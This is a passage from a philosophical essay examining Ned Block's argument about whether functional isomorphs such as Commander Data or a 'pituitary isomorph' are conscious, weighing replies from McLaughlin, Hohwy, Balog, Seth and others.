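Suppose a woman notices that the second hand of a watch sweeps smoothly instead of ticking. She infers that the watch has a spring and therefore needs winding. If she then opens the back and finds a battery, the sweeping hand no longer gives her any reason to wind it. Her brother took the sweeping hand as a sign that the watch was expensive. The battery should make him less sure, but the hand is still some evidence that he is right, because some expensive watches run on batteries.

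### Function as a sign of physical likeness

Brian McLaughlin, a philosopher at Rutgers, thinks we reason about other minds as the woman reasons about the watch. Block reports this argument, which McLaughlin made in response to Block's paper at a 2001 conference. McLaughlin argues that functional similarity is evidence that others are like us in their intrinsic physical properties, and that this physical similarity is our reason for thinking they are conscious. Intrinsic physical properties are roughly what something is made of and how the parts fit together. On his view, once we find out what Data is made of, Data's behaviour is no longer evidence that he is conscious.

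McLaughlin supported this with cases in which we judge whether something is conscious by its physical make-up rather than its function. A human baby functions very differently from an adult, but we readily call it conscious because we have independent evidence that it is physically like us. We would have little reason to think that a robot baby that functioned in the same way was conscious. McLaughlin said the same about a rabbit and a robot rabbit, though he found the case for the real rabbit less forceful than the case for the baby. A paralysed patient with Alzheimer's disease functions very little like the rest of us, yet we are confident that she has sensations. He concluded that physical make-up trumps function, so if Data is unlike us in the relevant physical respects, we should conclude that he isn't conscious.

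The pituitary isomorph is physically much more like us than Data is, since it has living brain tissue. But McLaughlin's argument concerns the *relevant* physical properties, and Block asks us to suppose that the isomorph lacks whatever distinguishes our conscious processes from our unconscious ones. On this account, the isomorph's wincing was only a sign that it had a pain process like ours, and we have now found that its process is different. The wincing therefore no longer gives us any reason to think the isomorph is conscious. With the invented numbers used earlier, the probability that it is conscious falls from 0.67 to 0.20. We would need further evidence to conclude that the isomorph is *not* conscious, as McLaughlin does about Data.

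McLaughlin's cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. A newborn does so little that matching it is weak evidence of anything, whereas the isomorph matches an adult. Block imagines asking Data whether red is closer to purple than blue is to yellow. People answer by drawing on a space of colour experiences with many dimensions, and Data must have something with a corresponding structure, which a robot that only cries and sucks doesn't need.

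With the Alzheimer's patient, our confidence does rest on evidence about her brain. But researchers learned which parts of the brain matter for sensation largely by studying people who could say what they felt, so the physical evidence about her depends on functional evidence about others. If function were evidence only of physical likeness, it is hard to see how researchers could have used it to learn which physical properties were relevant.

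### A survey about robot babies

McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, tested whether other people share the judgment about the robot baby. In their first study, they analysed answers from 81 people who had read about an imaginary Japanese company whose silicon and steel robots look and act just like a newborn, a koala, a praying mantis or a Venus flytrap. In one scenario, a bee stings both a real baby and its robot twin. People rated on a six-point scale how far they agreed that each felt pain, and answered similar questions about itches, warmth and pressure.

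Participants attributed much more feeling to the living things than to the robots. In a second study of 170 people, those who got every item right on a short test of reflective thinking were generally even less willing to attribute feelings to the robots. This suggests that the judgment is not just a gut reaction.

However, more people attributed feelings to the Venus flytrap than to the robot baby. McLaughlin and Rose suggest that people see the plant as physically more like us. If so, their standard of likeness is very rough, since a plant has no neurons. McLaughlin and Rose see no reason to think that a flytrap feels anything.

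In the story, the company also designed the robots to imitate living things. If we know that engineers built something to cry like a baby, we can explain its crying without mentioning pain, whatever it is made of. The survey therefore doesn't separate distrust of silicon from distrust of imitations. It also covered only outward behaviour, so a functionalist could agree with the majority by holding that the robots lacked a baby's internal organisation. McLaughlin and Rose leave the question of functional organisation for another occasion.

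### Block's three replies

Block first replies that Data may share a physical basis for consciousness with us, because consciousness might be the organisation we share with him, or the property of having either our realizers or his. Block says that if McLaughlin means "intrinsic" to exclude these options, he needs to argue for that. The same options are open for the pituitary isomorph. They give us a reason not to declare it unconscious, but they do little to restore the evidence that it is conscious, since Block thinks we have no idea how to find out whether either is true.

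His second reply is more important here. He agrees that a "substantial element" of our belief in other minds rests on an inference to a common material basis, but he argues that we also reason from similar effects to similar causes. The similar cause could be consciousness itself, even if it had a different material basis in each being, or none.

In the invented example, a conscious being was eight times as likely as an unconscious one to be an isomorph. Suppose the inference to a shared mechanism accounts for a factor of four and the rest of our reasoning for a factor of two. If the overlap removes only the factor of four, the odds that the isomorph is conscious are 1 to 2, or a probability of 0.33. This suggests that McLaughlin's account supports the "cancel" in Block's phrase "cancel or at least weaken", while Block's second reply supports only "weaken".

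Block's third reply is that evidence about function is hard to separate from evidence about physical structure. His example is the opponent-process theory of colour vision, which began in the nineteenth century with everyday observations. An afterimage has the complementary colour of whatever caused it, and some colours look both red and blue, but none looks both red and green. Researchers used behavioural data like these to work out, before anyone had discovered the physiology, that colour vision has two stages, with three types of receptor feeding two opponent channels. So if Data's colour judgments match ours, we have some reason to think his machinery has a similar abstract structure.

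We could say the same about the isomorph after learning that its cells are of the kind that regulate a gland. Its behaviour would still be evidence that it is physically like us in one way, in how its stages and channels are arranged. McLaughlin can answer that this is the wrong sort of likeness, but he would need a reason to think abstract structure has nothing to do with consciousness. Without one, the overlap may not completely cancel the evidence, even on his own account.

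### McLaughlin's later arguments

McLaughlin returned to Data in a 2019 chapter, which Ian Phillips discusses in his review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*. According to Phillips, McLaughlin argues that we could have a positive reason to generalise from ourselves to Data only if Superficialism were true, and that Superficialism is false. Data's very different physiology is then a "basic reason" to deny that he is conscious.

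McLaughlin argues that Superficialism is false, partly by citing cases in which people have experiences that lack their usual functional role. For example, some surgical patients wake up under anaesthetic, unable to move, and feel pain that they can't express or avoid. Phillips replies that such pain still has wide-ranging and traumatic effects on the patient's mind, so it keeps much of its usual role. McLaughlin also describes cases with fewer mental effects, such as a newborn whose autonomic nervous system has shut down completely, but Phillips doubts that we have firm intuitions about what that newborn feels.

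Block also answers, following Shoemaker, that we can count the paralysed patient as having the role if her brain, with no internal changes, could be part of a normally functioning person. Phillips concludes that McLaughlin's case against Superficialism is inconclusive.

Even a decisive case would show only that people can have an experience without the role, so the two are not identical. The doubt about the isomorph is whether a being can have the role without the experience, and the surgical patients provide no evidence about that.

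McLaughlin gives his present view in an interview, *The Nature of Subjective Experience* (McLaughlin and Sobrado, 2026). He thinks that if neuroscientists found that people have a certain experience exactly when they are in a certain neural state, the best explanation would be that the experience *is* that state. He says that this view faces "truly formidable challenges" but that philosophers can answer them. McLaughlin and Rose add in a note to their paper that McLaughlin favours the view that sentient silicon robots are impossible, and not only because the laws of nature happen to exclude them.

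If pain is identical to a particular neural state that the isomorph lacks, the isomorph isn't in pain. If its pituitary-regulating state were some other experience, unknown to us, people would also have that experience whenever the state occurred in them. But Block supposes that in people the state underlies only unconscious states. The overlap therefore rules out the isomorph's pain analogue being an experience of any kind, provided experiences are identical to states narrow enough for the isomorph to share with us. If an experience is identical to a larger state that includes the surroundings, the pituitary state could still be part of an experience.

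The human evidence would not establish this identity without further argument. Suppose people feel pain exactly when they are in a certain neural state, and they are in that state exactly when they have a certain functional property. Pain could then be identical to either the state or the property. To find out which, we would have to study a being that had one without the other, and we would already have to know whether that being was conscious. Block describes the same obstacle for laws of consciousness.

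### From like effects to like causes

McLaughlin and Rose quote John Stuart Mill's 1865 explanation of how he knew that other people had feelings. Mill said that other people have bodies like his, and that they act in ways he knows from his own case are caused by feelings. McLaughlin's account develops the first reason. The second is an inference from similar effects to similar causes.

We often reason in this way about things other than minds. If two students misspell the same five names in their essays, their teacher will suspect that they used the same source. She will be less suspicious if she learns that they worked from different books that contain the same mistakes. Block reports that Elliott Sober, in a paper on evolution and other minds, thinks our reason for attributing mental states to other people is common-cause reasoning of this kind. Block finds this plausible. He adds that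 the inference is weaker if there is evidence against a common cause, such as evidence that two beings are not related by descent or that their similar behaviour has different scientific bases.

The overlap is evidence of different bases, but it may also be evidence that the isomorph and people are related. A creature with the same kind of brain state that regulates our pituitary may well have inherited it from an ancestor we share. Bats and birds inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor, but that ancestor couldn't fly, and they evolved flight separately. Similarly, the isomorph and people may have inherited the pituitary state from a common ancestor and acquired the pain role separately, using different parts. Shared ancestry would then explain why both have the state, but it would not be a common cause of their wincing.

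Shared ancestry isn't essential to the inference. McLaughlin and Rose imagine scientists who build a human sperm and egg from basic molecules and grow a baby, Art, who is physically just like any other. Art has no ancestors, but McLaughlin and Rose are confident that he would be conscious. Block imagines a virus that replaces the DNA in an adult's cells with no noticeable effect on her consciousness. He thinks discoveries like this could convince us that a being with our mechanisms is conscious even if its DNA is different. So a shared mechanism could make up for missing ancestry, but in the pituitary example the shared mechanism is missing.

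### Newton's rule

In his 2016 book *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*, Michael Tye relies on a rule from Isaac Newton's *Principia* that we should assign the same causes to the same natural effects, as far as possible. Tye argues that if another creature behaves as we do when we are in pain, it is reasonable to prefer the view that pain causes its behaviour too, unless we have evidence that defeats the inference. He uses the rule to argue that fish, among other animals, are conscious.

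Newton applied his rule to the light of a kitchen fire and the light of the sun. He was partly right that they have the same cause, because both come from very hot matter. But burning keeps the fire hot, while nuclear fusion keeps the sun hot. Learning about fusion is a reason to stop believing that the sun is burning, but not to doubt that it is hot. The isomorph's pain could be like the sun's heat, produced by a different process, or it could be absent, as burning is from the sun, and Newton's rule doesn't settle which.

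The overlap also supports a similar inference against pain. If like causes have like effects, and the pituitary state occurs in people without any feeling, we should expect it to occur without feeling in the isomorph. The isomorph's wincing and complaining are therefore evidence that it feels pain, but the state behind them is evidence that it doesn't. Either inference could fail, since the wincing might have a different cause in the isomorph, and the pituitary state might have different effects there because its surroundings are different. For someone who relies on Newton's rule, the overlap is serious evidence against pain, but the rule doesn't make it decisive over the behaviour.

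### The electronic and the hydraulic computer

Some critics think that similar effects give us a stronger reason than this. Block considers the objection that our experiences help to cause our behaviour, so we can infer that experiences cause the same behaviour in Data. According to this objection, anyone who refuses to draw the inference must think that experience makes no causal difference.

Block replies with the comparison between the electronic and the hydraulic computer, described earlier. It answers the simplest form of the charge, because the hydraulic machine would stop working without its fluid, even though the electronic machine gets the same results with none.

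A more careful critic will say that the fluid matters only because it opens and closes valves, and that its wetness makes no difference to the sum the machine computes. Similarly, the state underlying pain might cause wincing because of its connections, while the way it feels contributes nothing. But the fluid does affect other things the machine does. Block points out elsewhere that machines with the same computational organisation differ in how long they take and how they fail. A hydraulic computer would stop if its fluid froze, for example. Feeling could likewise affect finer details of human behaviour that fall outside the role common sense describes. A merely superficial isomorph need not share those details, so a person who doubts that it is conscious can still hold that feelings have effects of their own.

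This answer wouldn't work for a being that functioned exactly as we do. The critic could then fairly ask what the feeling itself contributes, though a physicalist could reply that the feeling is the neural state that does the causing.

The computer example also has less bearing on the isomorph than it might seem. We can open the electronic machine and see that it contains no fluid. When we open the isomorph's head, we find pituitary-type states, but these don't show that feeling is absent unless feeling belongs to the realizer, as fluid does. If feeling were more like addition, which both machines perform, the isomorph could have it too. Block needs only the possibility that feeling is like the fluid, because he is answering the claim that like effects *must* have like causes. His reply doesn't settle how strongly like effects support an inference to like causes. Someone who had seen only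 hydraulic computers would have good reason, before opening the next one, to expect fluid in it.

### Consciousness as the best explanation

Inference to the best explanation means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Block says this is how we justify scientific identities. For example, we accept that water is H₂O because this explains facts such as why ice floats. But he thinks we could not argue this way for a physical basis of consciousness shared with Data unless we had already decided that Data was conscious.

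Hohwy (2004), in *Evidence, Explanation, and Experience*, objects that Block begs the question and ignores the fact that explanation can guide discovery. Hohwy thinks the best explanation can justify an interpretation of the evidence and lead us to discover consciousness in a creature whose physical realization differs from ours.

Block's own account of water gives this objection some support. He says that we accept the claim that water and H₂O are in the same places and the claim that they are identical together, as parts of one explanatory package, rather than establishing the first and then inferring the second. A defender of Hohwy could propose a similar package for the isomorph, in which it is conscious and its consciousness has a certain physical basis. We would then judge the package by how well it explained everything we knew, without first deciding whether the isomorph was conscious.

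Scientists have sometimes discovered things by working out what would explain their observations. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it. Astronomers could check both proposals with telescopes, but Block worries that we have no comparable way to check whether the isomorph has feelings. Such a check isn't always necessary, though, since scientists can also accept a hypothesis because it explains a wide range of facts that its rivals leave unconnected.

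Once we know the isomorph's realizers, we can in principle explain each wince by tracing signals through its nervous system, without mentioning feeling. This alone doesn't make feeling a bad explanation, because we could trace the signals in a person too, and she would still be in pain. A physicalist thinks the neural explanation and the explanation in terms of pain can describe the same events.

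The overlap is a problem for the conscious hypothesis because it makes a rival explanation simpler. We know, or are supposing, that pituitary-regulating states can operate without feeling. On the rival explanation, they also operate without feeling in the isomorph, and their new connections explain the wincing. The conscious hypothesis requires the extra assumption that a state unfelt in us becomes felt when it has those connections. The rival is better unless this assumption explains something further.

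The isomorph's history might explain why it talks about feelings at all. It is common sense that people describe their pains and sometimes wonder whether others feel the same, so the isomorph does this too. If it grew up among people, or if someone designed it to imitate us, we can explain its talk without supposing that it feels anything. If its species had never met ours and had invented its own words for what pain is like, the talk would be more surprising if the isomorph felt nothing, though one could still suggest that any brain organised like ours would produce it. Block doesn't give the isomorph a history, and he admits that he leaves the aims of Data's designer unspecified. For someone who reasons as Hohwy recommends, these details could matter as much as the kind of tissue.

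Effects that aren't part of common sense would also help. Suppose pain in people affected hearing, attention and learning in several ways that nobody expected, and researchers then found the same pattern in the isomorph. A single kind of cause in both would explain the match better than a series of coincidences. That cause might be consciousness, or a functional organisation that can occur without it. Phillips suggests that, other things being equal, we should prefer the most general high-level theory that fits the data, which he thinks favours psychofunctionalism over a biological theory. This preference would support the view that the isomorph is conscious. But a theory that covers more beings is better only if it is right about them, and a physicalist will say we haven't yet shown that it is right about the isomorph.

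Consciousness could still be the best explanation of the isomorph's behaviour after we discovered its realizers, but Block's description doesn't include enough to show that it is. Hohwy's proposal is most convincing as advice about what to look for next, such as an independent history or an unexpected pattern of effects.

### Where the overlap is decisive

The overlap cancels the functional evidence if that evidence mattered only because it indicated that the isomorph had a pain mechanism like ours, as McLaughlin's original argument implies, and if abstract structure isn't part of the mechanism. It shows that the isomorph isn't conscious only if we add something like his later view that experiences are identical to particular neural states, and if none of the isomorph's states includes the surroundings that experience may need.

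On the other accounts, the overlap is one consideration among several, because behaviour can be evidence of a feeling without first being evidence of a particular kind of tissue. Ancestry also matters in common-cause reasoning, and the isomorph's history and the finer details of its behaviour matter in inference to the best explanation. Block's own view is mixed in this way, since he accepts both the inference to a common material basis and the inference from like effects to like causes. His reply to McLaughlin therefore supports "weaken" better than "cancel".

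## Sharing our unconscious mechanisms compared with sharing none

Block didn't want his main argument, which concerns Commander Data, to depend on an overlap with our unconscious processes. So right after the pituitary passage, he adds conditions that leave Data's brain with almost nothing in common with ours. It isn't obvious whether this makes Data's claim to consciousness stronger or weaker than the pituitary isomorph's.

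### What Block stipulates about Data

Data is still a merely superficial isomorph, so we have no reason to suppose that his states and our conscious states share any physical property that could be the basis of a shared experience. Block makes an exception for properties formed with "or". If human pain is state N and Data's analogue of it is state S, then Data and a person in pain both have the property of being in N or S, whatever we stipulate.

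Block then rules out the overlap by specifying that Data's realizers share no properties with our brain mechanisms except ones that we also share with mindless inorganic things, such as toasters. For example, Data, people and toasters all contain molecules. Data's analogue of pain can't be the state that regulates our blood sugar, because that state is organic.

Data's functioning also doesn't depend on the activity of any part that is itself an isomorph of us. If a tiny crew member sat in Data's head and operated his limbs, his conversation would be evidence about her mind, and it would be unclear whether it was also evidence about his. The same condition excludes systems like Block's people of China, whose parts are people.

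Block wants Data to have a realizer that nobody could count as evidence against his being conscious, either by reflection or by appeal to a theory of human consciousness. He offers to add another condition if anyone thinks of a realizer he has missed. Data's description is therefore open-ended, and it comes close to stipulating that nothing about his brain is a defeater. Block suggests silicon chips "just to get an example on the table", but this doesn't settle whether a silicon brain would meet his conditions.

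### The third and fourth premises

Block's third premise is that a fundamentally different physical realizer is not by itself a ground of rational belief that a being lacks consciousness. A mere reason is weaker than a ground, so someone can accept this premise and still treat Data's silicon as a slight reason to doubt that he is conscious. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* similarly argues that a physical difference alone doesn't show that consciousness requires biology, because a physically different process may perform a similar function. This argument will appeal more to functionalists than to Block, who doesn't think that a similar function settles whether a being is conscious.

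Block's fourth premise is that we have no conception of a ground for believing that Data is conscious, or for believing that he isn't. Martine Nida-Rümelin suggested the word "meta-inaccessible" for this. Someone who doesn't know whether there are fish in a lake can still describe what would give her the answer, such as catching one. Block thinks we can't describe any such evidence in Data's case.

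Block admits that he has no argument for this premise that satisfies him, and hopes that readers will find it obvious. He tries to make it clear by discussing John Searle's claim that it is an empirical question whether a machine made of something like beer cans has the same causal powers as a brain. Block asks how anyone would test this. Searle suggested in conversation that he would know if he were the machine, but even if that is true, it doesn't give the rest of us a test.

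Block leaves open the possibility that we could find out whether a silicon isomorph is conscious. Human consciousness might involve a kind of oscillation that silicon could also produce. Godfrey-Smith, in *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, thinks that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce the oscillations he considers important. Even if it could, the same problem would arise for an isomorph that lacked the oscillations. A science of consciousness has to begin with humans and animals whose brains are like ours, and extending it to very different beings involves the same circularity as Block's law about the intensity of sensations.

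Present language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of it in the first person, so it isn't surprising that they talk as if they had a point of view. In a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block said it would have "some convincing force" if a machine expressed a first-person point of view after engineers had removed all first-person writing from its training data. This need not contradict his fourth premise, because it might be only a reason and not a ground. But if people can think of one new reason, they may think of better ones, and the premise describes only what we can conceive of now.

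### Which being has the weaker claim

Block's remarks seem to imply that we have more reason to think Data conscious than the pituitary isomorph. The isomorph shares our unconscious mechanisms, which cancels or weakens the reason for thinking it conscious, whereas Data's alien brain is no reason to think him unconscious. This result is surprising because the isomorph has living nerve cells and Data has chips.

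However, Block also says that people who meet Data will reasonably be sure that he is conscious, but that "finding out that he is not human cancels that ground of rational belief". The most consistent reading is that we lose this ground but keep the weaker reason that Data's functional likeness to us provides, while for the isomorph we may lose even that reason. On this reading, the two cases differ by at most a mere reason for believing.

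We can defend the ranking because we know something about the isomorph's mechanism. The pituitary-regulating state has operated in billions of people and, so far as we can tell, nobody has felt it. Nobody has observed Data's kind of state in a being known to be conscious or known not to be. Suppose a man with a headache finds two loose tablets in a drawer. He recognises one, which did nothing for his cough last winter, and he has never seen the other. The unfamiliar tablet is slightly more likely to help. The difference is small because a tablet that fails against coughs might still work on headaches, just as a state that is unfelt when it controls a gland might be felt when it plays the role of pain.

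One objection follows from McLaughlin's view that function is evidence of consciousness only because it indicates that others are physically like us. If experience requires the kind of process that underlies it in humans, Data and the isomorph both lack experience. The isomorph's overlap with our unconscious mechanisms then matters only because it shows that the isomorph's process is of some other kind, and the fact that Data is made of silicon shows the same about Data's process. On this view, neither has a stronger claim to consciousness than the other.

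Block's own assumptions raise another objection. He sets scepticism aside by saying that humans are undoubtedly conscious and that rocks and laptops undoubtedly aren't. But laptops run on etched silicon chips, and he supposes that Data's brain does too. So we do have information about Data's mechanism. Like the pituitary state, it operates without experience when it does a different job.

To the objection that familiar silicon machinery is clearly not conscious, Block gives much the same reply he gives McLaughlin, that Data may share a basis for consciousness with us. The same could be said of the isomorph, so this reply doesn't explain why sharing our unconscious mechanisms should count more strongly against consciousness than being made of silicon.

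A better answer would be that in humans we can compare conscious and unconscious processes in the same brain, and the pituitary example supposes that their mechanisms differ in kind. That contrast is some reason to think the mechanism helps explain why one process is felt and another isn't. We have no such contrast in silicon. Every silicon device in Block's picture is unconscious, apart from the one in dispute, so we can't tell whether laptops feel nothing because of their chips or because nothing in a laptop plays the role of pain. "Silicon chip" is also a very broad kind, like "firing neuron". The evidence from laptops is therefore weaker than the evidence from the pituitary, but it still weakens the case for the isomorph's consciousness, though we don't know by how much.

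### Two ways an alien being could be conscious

In his first reply to McLaughlin, Block mentioned two ways Data could be conscious even if physicalism is true. Consciousness might be the property of having either our realizer or Data's, which he calls Disjunctivism, or it might be the organisation we share with Data, which is the view called Superficialism.

Block sees no logical flaw in Disjunctivism, since economists study properties that have no single physical nature, and consciousness could be similar. But he thinks nobody could have a good reason to believe it. When water freezes, its molecules form a lattice, but molten glass hardens without forming one. We could define freezing as "forming a lattice or hardening without one", and then glass would count as frozen. Scientists prefer to describe two processes, because lumping them together explains nothing. Block expects that a definition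 of consciousness that lumps our brain states together with Data's would also explain nothing.

Jade is either of two minerals, nephrite or jadeite, but it is little more than a name that people gave to both. A phenomenal realist, however, thinks that conscious beings have something real in common. She also wants to be able to ask why Data's state feels like our pain and not like an itch. If pain simply *is* N or S, that question has no answer, just as there is no answer to why water is H₂O.

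The simplest form of Disjunctivism can't support the claim that the pituitary isomorph feels pain. Suppose that pain is the property of being in N or P, where P is the state that regulates the pituitary. People would then be in pain whenever P occurred in them, which is most of the time, and this contradicts P3. The matching hypothesis about Data, that pain is the property of being in N or S, remains open because S never occurs in people. This difference is a more definite reason to rank Data above the isomorph than the general point about information is.

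A Disjunctivist could reply that pain is N, or P *when P plays the role of pain*. Human hormone control doesn't meet that description. The reply also fits Block's wording, since he speaks of Data's electronic realization of "our shared functional state", which already mentions the role. But on this view P is enough for pain only when it plays the right role. That raises the question of whether P contributes anything, and someone who concludes that it doesn't has moved to Superficialism.

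Another reply doesn't appeal to the functional role. If human pain needs a wider neural background, then N by itself isn't pain, and the first half of the disjunction should describe the whole brain state. The second half can then describe the isomorph's whole brain state, which never occurs in people either. On that version of Disjunctivism, the case for the isomorph being conscious is no weaker than the case for Data.

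Superficialism supports the case for consciousness equally in both beings. The isomorph is stipulated to have our everyday organisation, and human hormone control is not a counterexample, because P doesn't play the role of pain in us. Superficialists and deflationists both disregard the overlap in mechanisms, but Superficialists appeal to what consciousness has turned out to be, while deflationists appeal to what the word means. Block's objection about pain and perceived pitch applies equally to Superficialism in both cases.

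Nida-Rümelin pointed out that our everyday organisation brings with it a vast, perhaps infinite, number of other properties, any of which might be the nature of consciousness. The isomorph has all of these properties as well. Block answers that we can eliminate some, such as having complex inputs and outputs, because mindless computers have them too, but he allows that others may be harder to dismiss.

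Block holds, however, that the only physicalist hypothesis we can conceive of a reason to accept is that all conscious beings, and nothing else, share some deep, unified scientific property. Under Block's stipulations, Data lacks this property. The isomorph probably lacks it too, though its tissue makes it slightly more likely than Data to have it.

### Whether there is a fact to find

So far we have assumed that each being either is or isn't conscious. Hartry Field and David Papineau questioned this in comments on an earlier version of Block's paper. They suggested that our concept of consciousness is based on creatures built like us, so the concept doesn't settle how to apply it to a creature built very differently. Similarly, if explorers found an alien plant whose tissue was like wood in some ways and unlike it in others, they would have to decide whether to call it wood, because there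 would be no hidden fact to discover.

If the tissue of the alien plant turned out to be bone, the explorers would be less free to call it "wood", because our use of the word already excludes bone. Similarly, our concept of consciousness already excludes the pituitary-regulating state as it occurs in people, whereas we have never had to apply it to a being like Data. Someone who agrees with Field and Papineau might therefore say that Data's case is undecided while the isomorph's leans towards "no". But the isomorph's state has a new role, so the comparison with bone isn't exact.

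Block replies that a phenomenal realist shouldn't accept that the matter is up to us. If Disjunctivism or Superficialism is true, there is a fact about whether Data is conscious, even if we can't find it out. He allows that Data could be a borderline case, as a fish might be, but says that our ignorance is no reason to think so.

He also argues that we can't settle the question by choosing a definition of "conscious". It is unclear whether "water" covers heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, but we can settle that by deciding either way. If we decide that "conscious" applies only to beings with our kind of brain, Block thinks we can still ask whether what Data has when he is injured *feels the same* as what we have.

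The reply is convincing only to someone who already thinks that "feels the same" refers to something definite. Papineau could say that this phrase also gets its meaning from creatures like us and becomes unclear in the same cases. Block mentions a similar position, as a way of weakening phenomenal realism, on which comparisons of experience make sense between beings with a similar physical basis but are either false or have no truth value between other beings. A supporter would have to decide how similar the physical basis must be, and the isomorph, which has human kinds of tissue performing unfamiliar functions, would be a harder case than Data.

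Balog, in *Hard, Harder, Hardest*, calls the underlying difficulty the Hardest Problem. She asks us to suppose that a human experience always occurs with a brain state N and two functional states, F1 and F2. Perhaps only humans have N, while fish share F1 with us, and fish and robots both share F2. Robots can then have the experience if our concept of it refers to F2, but not if it refers to N. A physicalist has to say what makes the concept refer to one of these states and not the others. It is hard to see what physical fact could do this, since all three states are present whenever a person applies the concept to her own experience. The pituitary isomorph lacks N, and whether it has F1 or F2 depends on how much detail those states involve beyond what common sense specifies.

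Balog nevertheless thinks that the supposed indeterminacy is a misconception. Her approach, which she takes from Brian Loar, explains the puzzling features of experience by the special way we think about it. On this view, we form the concept of a pain by attending to the pain itself, and the concept refers to it directly rather than through a description such as "whatever makes people wince". In earlier work, she argued that the experience is part of the thought.

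If Balog is right, the lack of a physical or functional definition doesn't make the concept vague, because the concept never depended on one. This answers anyone who infers indeterminacy merely from our inability to say what experience is. It is less clear how directness alone could make the concept refer to N rather than F1, since a person attending to her pain is in both states. Balog also assumes that not every combination of properties is a genuine state, which reduces the number of candidates. But N, F1 and F2 could all be genuine, so she still has to explain why the concept refers to only one of them. Even a successful account might not help with the isomorph in practice, because a concept can refer to something definite without our being able to tell what it is.

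### Block's paper on meat machines

Block returned to roles and realizers in 2025 with *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, an opinion piece in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, this time considering actual computers and simple animals. He challenges computational functionalism, the view that carrying out certain computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. He thinks equal attention should go to the hypothesis that experience also depends on "subcomputational" processes, the biological mechanisms that carry out the computations in us.

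"Meat" is a joke from a short story, and Block doesn't think the material itself matters. He told Carroll that neurons might work with different ions, or perhaps even in silicon, if the mechanisms were similar enough. He said the neuroscientist Anil Seth, by contrast, thinks the material is what counts. Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, though *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes his position as intermediate, which he calls "substrate flexibility".

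Block supports his hypothesis by arguing that we don't know whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing. Some processes still occur when a different medium carries out their computations. For example, a machine that does the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning. Freezing is different, since a computer can carry out any computation that describes freezing without anything in it freezing.

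Block's candidate for the important mechanism is electrochemical signalling. A signal travels electrically within a nerve cell, and usually crosses to the next cell as a chemical. Comb jellies, which may have been the first animals to branch off from the rest, have an almost purely electrical nervous system during at least one stage of life. More complex animals evolved from animals with electrochemical nervous systems, not from comb jellies. Block wonders whether electrochemical signalling also led to consciousness. He calls this speculation, and told Carroll that newer findings may count against the idea that comb jellies branched off first. A functionalist can explain the same history by saying that chemical signals make learning more flexible, and that flexible learning led to complex behaviour.

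This hypothesis could reverse the earlier ranking. The cells that control the pituitary signal electrochemically, unlike Data's chips. If experience requires electrochemical signalling in the right role, the pituitary isomorph is conscious and Data isn't. The following table compares them on four views of what experience requires.

| What experience requires | Data | Pituitary isomorph |
|---|---|---|
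| Our everyday functional organisation | Conscious | Conscious |
| That organisation, running on electrochemical signals | Not conscious | Conscious |
| The kind of process that only conscious human states have | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| That organisation, running on one of several suitable kinds of process | Unknown | Doubtful, since its kind of process is unfelt in us |

Suppose someone gives these views probabilities of 20, 5, 40 and 35 per cent, in that order, and on the last view gives Data a one in two chance of being conscious and the isomorph one in ten. Data's overall probability of being conscious is then 0.20 + 0.175, or about 0.38, and the isomorph's is 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.035, or about 0.29. If she instead gives the four views 20, 20, 40 and 20 per cent, Data's probability falls to 0.30 and the isomorph's rises to 0.42. These figures are invented, but they show that whether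 Data is more likely than the isomorph to be conscious depends on how probable one finds Block's later hypothesis.

Block told Carroll that when we judge an alien being, we have to extrapolate from ourselves, using either our computational or our subcomputational properties. He sees no reason to prefer either and would give each 50 per cent. But sharing our subcomputational properties could mean sharing our electrochemical signals, which the isomorph does, or sharing whatever distinguishes our conscious processes from our unconscious ones, which it does not.

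*Does consciousness require biology?*, a reply from October 2025, objects that Block gives no mechanism, and reports that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau reacted similarly. A realizer always has its own causes and effects, so it also plays a role, at a lower level. The dispute may then be about which level matters, and Block hasn't said what problem his extra level would solve or how a scientist could test for it. The demand for a mechanism is reasonable, and it applies to the pituitary example too, since Block doesn't say what about the pituitary-regulating state might prevent experience. Still, Block claims only that the hypothesis is as plausible as its rival, and the lack of a mechanism doesn't show that it is less plausible.

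Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), divides views like Block's into two kinds. According to the first, computers can't achieve some important kind of sophistication that brains have. According to the second, computers could do everything that makes a being seem conscious but still lack some necessary low-level process. Only the second applies to Data, because he has our abilities by stipulation. Schwitzgebel finds neither kind of view entirely compelling.

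Rejecting computational functionalism doesn't settle Data's case either. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* points out that some non-computational functionalist views and some non-functionalist views allow for conscious machines. Block's emphasis on mechanisms also leaves that possibility open, provided someone could build the right mechanism artificially.

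### Machines that do what we do unconsciously

People sometimes doubt that machines are conscious for a reason that sounds like the pituitary example. In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017), Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argued that the machines of the time mostly carried out computations that the human brain carries out unconsciously. For example, people can recognise a face or understand a word without consciously seeing it, and image-recognition software does comparable work. They contrasted these computations with two other kinds, one that makes information available throughout a system and one that lets the system monitor its own performance.

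This overlap is in processing rather than in physical states. The pituitary isomorph has a physical state that is unconscious in us but plays the functional role of a conscious one. The machines that Dehaene and his colleagues described have unfamiliar physical states that play the functional role of our unconscious ones. Commander Data fits neither description, because his physical states are nothing like ours and he reasons about his injuries and reports them.

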